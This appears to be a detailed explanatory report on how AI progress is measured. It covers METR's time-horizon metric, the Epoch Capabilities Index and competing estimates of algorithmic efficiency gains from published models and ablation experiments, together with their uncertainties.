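METR has no horizon for GPT-3 on the new suite because it would have had to change its agent software substantially to run the model. Neighbouring models allow a rough estimate. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds. If the horizon grew from two seconds at the long-run rate, it would have reached about ten seconds by GPT-3's release. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly 2,000 times that estimate.

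On the first suite, the long-run doubling time is 196 days (162 to 223), or about 3.6-fold growth a year. METR gets the same central figure when it combines values from the new suite with the older values for models from before 2023. On the new suite, the doubling time has been 131 days (107 to 161) since 2023, or nearly sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days since 2024.

The acceleration is also visible in individual models. In METR's comparison runs on the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, hardly longer than GPT-4's fourteen months earlier. Over the next eighteen months the longest horizon grew 64-fold, doubling about every three months.

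The exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. On the first suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite gave a shorter doubling time, even though most of the models were the same, because its tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated performance and raised GPT-5's.

Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could matter more. If METR's figures for long tasks were three times too high and its figures for short ones were right, correcting them would remove about 1.6 doublings. There have been about 13 doublings since GPT-2, so the long-run doubling time would be only about 14% longer. But there have been only six since GPT-4o, so the doubling time over that period would be 36% longer. The long-run trend is therefore much better established than the size of the recent speed-up. In a note for METR, a researcher who worked on the original paper reports that a colleague has raised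 the same concern about 2025.

METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting, which it corrected in March 2026. The fit included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made the curves flatter than the data justified. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The values in the table predate this correction. A full 20% reduction would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, a third of one doubling, and would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 by about 5%.

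The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and it grows as models approach the limit of METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). So METR's suite saturates too, though it took longer to do so than most benchmarks.

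### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses existing benchmark scores and needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores.

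This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, two benchmarks might each have a slope of 1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a middle model 88%, which puts them 2 units apart. On the hard one, the middle model scores 12% and a new model 50%, which puts them another 2 units apart. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models with overlapping tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with results on three or fewer.

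The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results to get the ECI. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume that capability rises over time.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the original scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), but the rise was uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4, reached 1.81, a gain of only 0.21. GPT-5 was released fourteen months later and added another 0.84.

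On the rescaled index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) 142.3 and GPT-5 150. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI later calculated that the leading score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

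METR's measure and the ECI therefore both show faster progress from about 2024. They also agree fairly well on individual models. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their fitted formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The estimates of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5 are close to METR's own. This agreement is reassuring but not fully independent evidence, because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

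Reducing a model to one number also hides its strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better on SWE-bench than their overall capability predicts, but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because so few models have done well enough on them to show where scores start to rise steeply with capability.

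Since 2025, the time horizon has grown to about a work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this result from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 study with longer tasks. The ECI was still rising at 14 points a year that month.

### Tuning, reliability and real work

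Developers can raise a score by training for the test, sometimes without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks in METR's data. Their topics are public, so a company could train on similar tasks.

METR checked whether training on public tasks had affected its results by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are publicly available. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks. Its developer, Anthropic, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result. But the check can't rule out training on similar private material. Any task that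 software can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, and developers now train on such tasks extensively.

Many jobs are not worth handing to a system that fails half the time, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The size of this gap is uncertain because METR fits the whole curve of success rate against task length with only two parameters. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and its researcher estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

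The horizons also apply only to certain kinds of work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons differed widely in length. Those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Even within software, METR compares models with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first hours of a contract. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

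In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from such problems that the measure is almost uninformative about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks require no cooperation or competition with other agents, seldom involve scarce resources, and are scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgment. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read a five-hour horizon as the ability to do five hours of an engineer's work. They are weaker objections to the growth rate, since a bias that is the same for every model and task length leaves the doubling time unchanged. The measured rate would be too high, however, if models improved more slowly on realistic tasks than on METR's.

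OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some evidence on that from the company's own research work in 2026. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in these ranges take three and six hours, METR's formula would put the 50% horizon at a little under one hour in March and a little over two in October. Both horizons are far below the work week on METR's tasks, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than the trend on METR's tests. The calculation is rough because it uses only two success rates for each month and because the researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

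*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the company's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder for AI models. In its November 2026 study, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

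## Estimates of software progress from published models

Researchers cannot observe software progress directly, so they infer it from published models. They estimate how much growth in training compute contributed to the rise in capability and attribute the rest to software. This requires each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. Estimates for language models range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, and the uncertainty around most of them is even wider than that range.

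### Two ways to infer the rate

Anson Ho, who led two of the main studies, calls the two methods "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

Catch-up progress is the speed at which the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. To estimate it, a researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and lists each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher then plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line. For example, if the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2023 and the model that matched it with the least compute two years later took 10²³, the compute needed for that score fell a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. The method needs no theory of how capability depends on compute, but it does need several models with nearly the same score and known compute,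 and often only three to eight qualify.

The statistical method uses all the models at once. The researcher assumes a formula that links capability to compute and date, and a computer finds the constants that fit best. A simple version is

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute in FLOP. The constant k is the capability that each unit of ln F adds, and b is the quality of the software, which rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Setting the old and new capability equal gives k ln F₁ + b = k ln F₂ + b + Δb, and so

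F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k)

This ratio is the yearly rate of software progress. Recent models usually have both more compute and better software than older ones, so it is hard to tell from the data which made them better. If the fit makes k too large, it also makes Δb too small, and both errors make the estimated rate too low.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The statistical approach began with image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, studied more than a hundred computer vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, and their estimate that better algorithms increased effective compute roughly threefold a year became the standard one.

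Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models, mostly from published papers, and could use about 231 of them. These date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest took more than 100 million times as much compute to train as the smallest. Each had a loss on one of three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one from an older collection called Penn Treebank. The researchers used at most three models from any one paper, to keep a few papers from dominating the result. They also left out distilled models and models that looked up text while predicting, because they expected these to scale differently.

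Their formula is the 2022 scaling law with the date added:

L = (a₁/N^α) × e^(−α_y t) + (a₂/D^β) × e^(−β_y t)

L, N and D again stand for loss, parameters and training data, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The other values come from the fit. The two exponential factors are new. For a given model size and amount of training data, they make the predicted loss lower the later the model came out. Ho and colleagues dropped L₀, the error that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

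The rate again comes from ratios of constants. The central estimates are β = 0.040 and β_y = 0.036, so a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the training data by e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46. For parameters, α = 0.068 and α_y = 0.004, which gives a factor of only 1.06. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the equivalent increase in compute is the product of the two factors, or 2.6.

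Ho and colleagues then repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of their data. In the median resample, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, and the source of the commonly cited "threefold" figure. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The combined effect of α_y and β_y is reasonably stable, but the split between data and parameters is unreliable, because neither term differs significantly from zero by itself and one tended to rise in the resamples when the other fell.

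Even the estimate of the combined effect depends on choices unrelated to AI progress. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it. Pooling the ten best versions barely changes the median doubling time, to 7.8 months, but widens the interval to 1.5–17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months means growth of more than 250-fold a year.

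Ho and colleagues also tried measuring training data by how much text a model read during training, including repeats, instead of by the size of the dataset. When they excluded models whose number of repeats was unknown, the halving time dropped to 3.5 months, or nearly elevenfold progress a year. When they kept those models and assumed that each had read its data once, it was 9.1 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. They call these results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, but the roughly fourfold difference in annual rates shows that the central estimate is imprecise and depends heavily on how models with unknown repeats are treated. A later calculation with updated data, which Epoch AI reports, kept the central estimate of 3× a year and widened the 95% interval to 1.5× to 64×.

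As a check, they also plotted trend lines for the compute needed to match a given model's loss. For GPT-2, it halved every 5.9 months, a 4.1-fold reduction per year. For Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, it halved every 6.9 months (3.3-fold per year), and for Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, every 14.9 months (1.7-fold per year). These results fall on both sides of the main estimate, which gives it some support, but they vary widely with the target model.

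Loss on a Wikipedia text also depends on things other than the quality of the method. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e^L, and a year of progress in this study lowers it by about 10%. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to its training data, without enlarging the total, cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that equals nearly four years of progress, but some of the gain comes from training on text that resembles the test. Longer contexts also lower the loss, because a model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this effect lowered the loss each year by 10–60% as much as all measured algorithmic progress did. They still think inconsistent testing has too small an effect to explain the trend.

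"Algorithmic progress in language models" also looks for single large steps, and estimates the gain from the Transformer. Adding a term to the formula for the 103 Transformers among its models gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The paper finds no strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down over the period, though its data could have shown only a drastic change.

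Compute still contributed more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement from an older model to a newer one among its causes. They replaced the older model's parameters, data and two efficiency factors with the newer model's one at a time, recorded how far the predicted perplexity fell at each step, and averaged over every possible order of replacement. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, more parameters and data account for 81% of the improvement and better efficiency for 19%. From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, the shares are 93% and 7%. Across all the pairs they examined, scaling contributed roughly 60–95% of the improvement.

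Most of those shares are higher than the two-thirds that the same study attributes to compute in its sum of logarithms, partly because compute grew unusually fast between the later pairs of models. The shares also describe how well models predict text, up to 2023 at the latest, and exclude gains from post-training.

### Laboratories with better methods

The formula gives every model with the same publication date the same software quality, but developers are unlikely to be equally good at training models in any given month, as a comparison between a university group and OpenAI illustrates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that these differences can greatly raise or lower the estimated rate.

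If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest training runs, larger runs have a lower loss partly because of their size and partly because of better methods, but the fit attributes the whole difference to size. The estimate of β is then too large, and because the estimated rate of software progress depends on β_y/β, that rate is too low. If the laboratories with the best methods use less compute than their rivals, the estimated rate is too high.

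Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company that can assemble an enormous dataset probably has engineers who are good at other things too. But a company with much better methods can release the leading model after a modest training run, and then has little reason to pay for a larger one. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

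To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated losses using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year and gave each model a random bonus or penalty for the quality of its methods. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how widely he let quality vary, which is a guess.

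Estimates of the exponent β also differ. When researchers train a series of models with one fixed method and vary only the resources, which rules out differences between laboratories, β comes out at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else differs, that study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and software would improve by about 12% a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

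The factor of nine is probably too harsh. Whitfill calls his argument a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues point out that about 80% of their models with known compute fall between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where curves with quite different exponents look much alike.

The missing L₀ may also matter. The experiments measure how fast the removable part of the loss shrinks, but a formula without L₀ describes the whole loss, which shrinks proportionally more slowly. Omitting L₀ therefore makes β smaller, but it makes β_y smaller by the same proportion, so their ratio and the estimated rate hardly change. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they included L₀, but the fit set L₀ close to zero, so the test was inconclusive.

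Whitfill's general point holds regardless of the factor, and it applies to nearly every estimate from published models. As remedies, he suggests running experiments in which researchers randomly assign the compute or the algorithm, or looking for events that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### From text prediction to test scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by a second team led by Ho, partly avoided the problem. The team combined the capability scores behind the ECI (1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5) with training compute and release dates. They used the formula C = k ln F + b but estimated k only within families of models. Models in a family differ in size but share algorithms and data, so differences in their capability come from compute rather than from a better laboratory or a later date.

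Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. After estimating k, Ho and colleagues calculated b for every other model by subtracting k ln F from its capability. They measured how fast b had risen among the models at the frontier of capability, leaving out those they knew to be distilled.

For the original LLaMA family, k is 0.18. Multiplying training compute by ten therefore adds 0.18 × ln 10, or 0.41 units of capability. With this value of k, b rose by 0.30 a year at the frontier, which means that a developer with a constant compute budget would have gained 0.30 units a year from software alone. The rate of software progress is

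exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.30/0.18) = exp(1.67) ≈ 5

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about fivefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10.

The other two families give different rates. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which leads to about 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which leads to about 20×. The rate is so sensitive to k because k enters the calculation twice. When k is smaller, compute accounts for less of each new model's capability, which raises Δb, and Δb is then divided by that smaller k. Distillation could explain a low k, since small models that learned from a larger one in the same family would do better than their own compute suggests. As far as Ho and colleagues know, however, the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models were not distilled. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no good reason to drop it.

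The average k over the three families is 0.168 and the matching Δb is 0.297, which gives the study's central estimate of 6× a year. The intervals for the families together span 1× to 50×. The study estimates k from twelve models, all from a single company, so the central estimate is fragile.

In the same study, an ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives about 20× a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. If Ho and colleagues instead estimate k from all models with known compute and leave the date out of that step, k rises to 0.22 and the rate at the frontier of capability falls to 2.7× a year. They consider this figure too low because later models have both more compute and better software, so k includes part of the software's effect. The gap between 2.7× and 20× comes mainly from how a regression divides the gains between compute and software, which grew together.

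Ho and colleagues also divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and drew a trend line for the least compute that had produced a model in each band. Ten bands had enough models to estimate a rate. The median was a reduction in compute of about 10× a year, but individual bands ranged from 2× to 400×. Models released close together can distort the slope of a line. GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4 and came out about a month later. Extended over a year, that drop would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

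Most of these figures are higher than the 2024 study's 3×, and they measure something broader because test scores reflect post-training, which that study excluded. The recorded compute, however, is mostly pretraining compute. Developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results large laboratories publish with other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

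The formula also assumes that software progress saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption, and controlled experiments suggest it is wrong.

### Catching up with the frontier

The highest of the well-known estimates appeared later the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher looked only at catch-up progress in models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with record-low compute.

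On the median line, the compute needed for a given score fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted average, giving more weight to the lines he trusted more, and got 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60-fold, or a halving every two months. Much of the difference between 16 and 60 comes from the line for a score of 45, where the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year.

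The trend line for this capability band starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for what Grok 3 could do, so the line overstates progress by including a return to normal compute use as if training had become ten times more efficient in a week.

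A reader of Scher's post made this into a general objection. He argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, drove the results because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He expected the method to agree with earlier estimates once those models were excluded. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim but said this was still a significant change from dropping two models.

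Scher acknowledged a related weakness. The data leave out some efficient models, including OpenAI's o1, because there are no good estimates of their compute. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

Scher's method is more sensitive to errors in the compute estimates than a regression, where they partly cancel out. It selects the model with the least compute at each score, so it tends to select models whose compute estimates are too low. An early version of his analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models, and he corrected the errors he found.

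Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of reduction equal to 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the extra compute for each use offsets part of the reduction in training compute. The same tradeoff affects many of the recent models behind his lines, because he used their scores at the highest reasoning effort.

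Scher deliberately included distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of other models. Companies can use distillation to catch up with the leader, so it should count in a forecast of how soon other developers will be able to afford a dangerous capability. The leader has no better model to learn from, so distillation should be excluded from an estimate of how fast the most capable models would improve if compute stopped growing. A rate of 16× or more a year is therefore believable for catch-up progress but is much weaker evidence about progress at the frontier. After considering other studies as well, Scher estimates overall catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

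### Equal compute, five years apart

Epoch AI also estimated software progress by comparing two OpenAI models, instead of fitting a line through a few record holders. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Epoch AI converted this difference into compute based on how MMLU scores had risen with pretraining compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It estimated software progress of 2× to 5× a year.

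Over the five years and two months between the two releases, this adds up to a gain of about 36-fold to 4,000-fold. This simple comparison covers only one pair of models and one test. The newer model is also a reasoning model, so part of its advantage comes from doing more computation while it answers. If OpenAI trained it on the outputs of a larger model, the comparison also leaves out the larger model's compute.

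After weighing all these estimates in February 2026, Ho's best guess was that software improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, when all training compute, including post-training, is counted. He says the guess might change from one day to the next. He believes the rate is at least several-fold mainly because estimates made with different methods agree on this, including one of 3× a year (2× to 40×) that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made from METR's time horizons. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it would be if the studies were independent, because the Rosetta Stone study and Scher's both rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates and on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

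Ho is uneasy about his own estimate of 10× a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024). The two models do not look different enough in design to explain a gain that large, and he suspects that much of it came from better data and from methods whose benefit grows with scale.

The table gives the estimates as factors per year.

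| Estimate | Period | Data | What it counts | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss of about 231 models on three texts | Pretraining only | 2.7×, usually rounded to 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, k from LLaMA families | 2023–2025 | Capability scores from 38 benchmarks | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× across families |
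| Same study, lines on a graph | 2023–2025 | Same scores, ten capability bands | Catch-up progress | 10× | 2–400× across bands |
| Same study, regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | Same scores | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Catch-up progress, with distillation and some post-training | 16× and about 60× | None given |
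| MIRI, overall judgement | 2023–2025 and the year after | The lines above and earlier studies | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 | 2020–2025 | MMLU scores | All differences between the two models | 2–5× | None given |
| Epoch AI, Ho's overall judgement | Rate as of early 2026 | All the studies above | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

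## Controlled training experiments and the effect of scale

Researchers can also study software progress by training models themselves. In an ablation, they remove one component of a model or swap it for an older version, retrain the model from scratch and measure how much worse it performs. Both models come from the same team and are trained on the same data, so the changed component must have caused any difference beyond the random variation between runs. Published models seldom allow this comparison because any two usually differ in data, size, developer and dozens of design choices. Whitfill therefore proposed experiments as a remedy for the bias in statistical estimates.

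Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. Most of the improvements they tested saved little compute. They attribute most of the gain to the Transformer, whose advantage over its predecessor seems to grow with the size of the training run.

### Small gains from single components

The ablations started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. The team tried at least three learning rates for each variant, since a component can look bad only because the settings suit its replacement. They then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A Transformer reaches that loss with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 300 million times less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

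The table shows how many times less compute the model needed with the newer version of each component.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | After each block of layers | Before each block | 1.87× |
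| Formula for normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

The optimiser result depends heavily on how well the older method is tuned. SGD did very badly when the model processed more than 128 passages between adjustments. With smaller batches and other settings from a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues, the gap shrank to the 1.67 in the table. Papers that introduced an improvement also usually reported a much larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found in later papers or in their own experiments. Developers who propose a new method have little reason to spend weeks tuning the old one.

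The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a 2017-style Transformer, with the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than this one, but the measured factor was 1.33. When the team compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, its predecessor, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

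They explain this by saying that the components of a modern design suit each other. An old component may hurt performance more in a modern model than it did in older ones, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed historically. The size of the exaggeration is unclear, because the estimate depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, but the team got 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55, when they read the same comparison off individual training curves.

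Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used gains of up to twofold for mixture-of-experts models, about 1.6-fold for better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and about threefold for better data. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

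### LSTMs against Transformers at different sizes

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute in larger runs. To test this, the team trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones.

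Gundlach and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair to the older design. They tuned the learning rate of each design with equal effort and left out dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout only hurt performance, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

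For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted 1.9 for the error no model can remove, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. The Transformer's line was steeper, and in the first version of the paper its advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The lines for the modern and the 2017-style Transformer were almost parallel, as were those for the two optimisers, so those newer components seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

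Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech. But in 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope between translation models built from Transformers and models that combined Transformers with LSTMs.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The second improvement whose value depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. If a developer keeps enlarging the model but adds little data, the data term of the scaling law dominates the error, and adding parameters does little to reduce it.

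In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result to using small test models, omitting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers from the parameter count, and using the same length of warm-up (the period when the learning rate gradually rises) in every run.

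GPT-3 shows how far apart the two rules are. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to Hoffmann's, known as Chinchilla scaling, without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. The two rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge above it. For a typical large run in 2023, they calculated that switching to Chinchilla scaling is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute. The factor is larger for larger runs, although the slope of the underlying scaling law stays the same.

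### The extrapolation to 2023

Combining these results, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at 2023 compute levels, which they estimate at about 10²² FLOP based on the trend in notable models. Replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style Transformer, still scaled by Kaplan's rule, contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, roughly the 1.33 from newer components multiplied by the twofold allowance for mixture-of-experts. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, Chinchilla scaling for 16% and the rest for 12%.

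The total is within a factor of seven of the 22,000 estimated from published models. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements that nobody has tested could account for the difference.

The first version of the paper gave larger total gains, 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025. Later commentary still quotes the 2025 figure, as "over 20,000×" in Epoch AI's newsletter and as 21,400 in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. For 2023, nearly all of the revision is in the Transformer's contribution, which fell from 725-fold to 352-fold.

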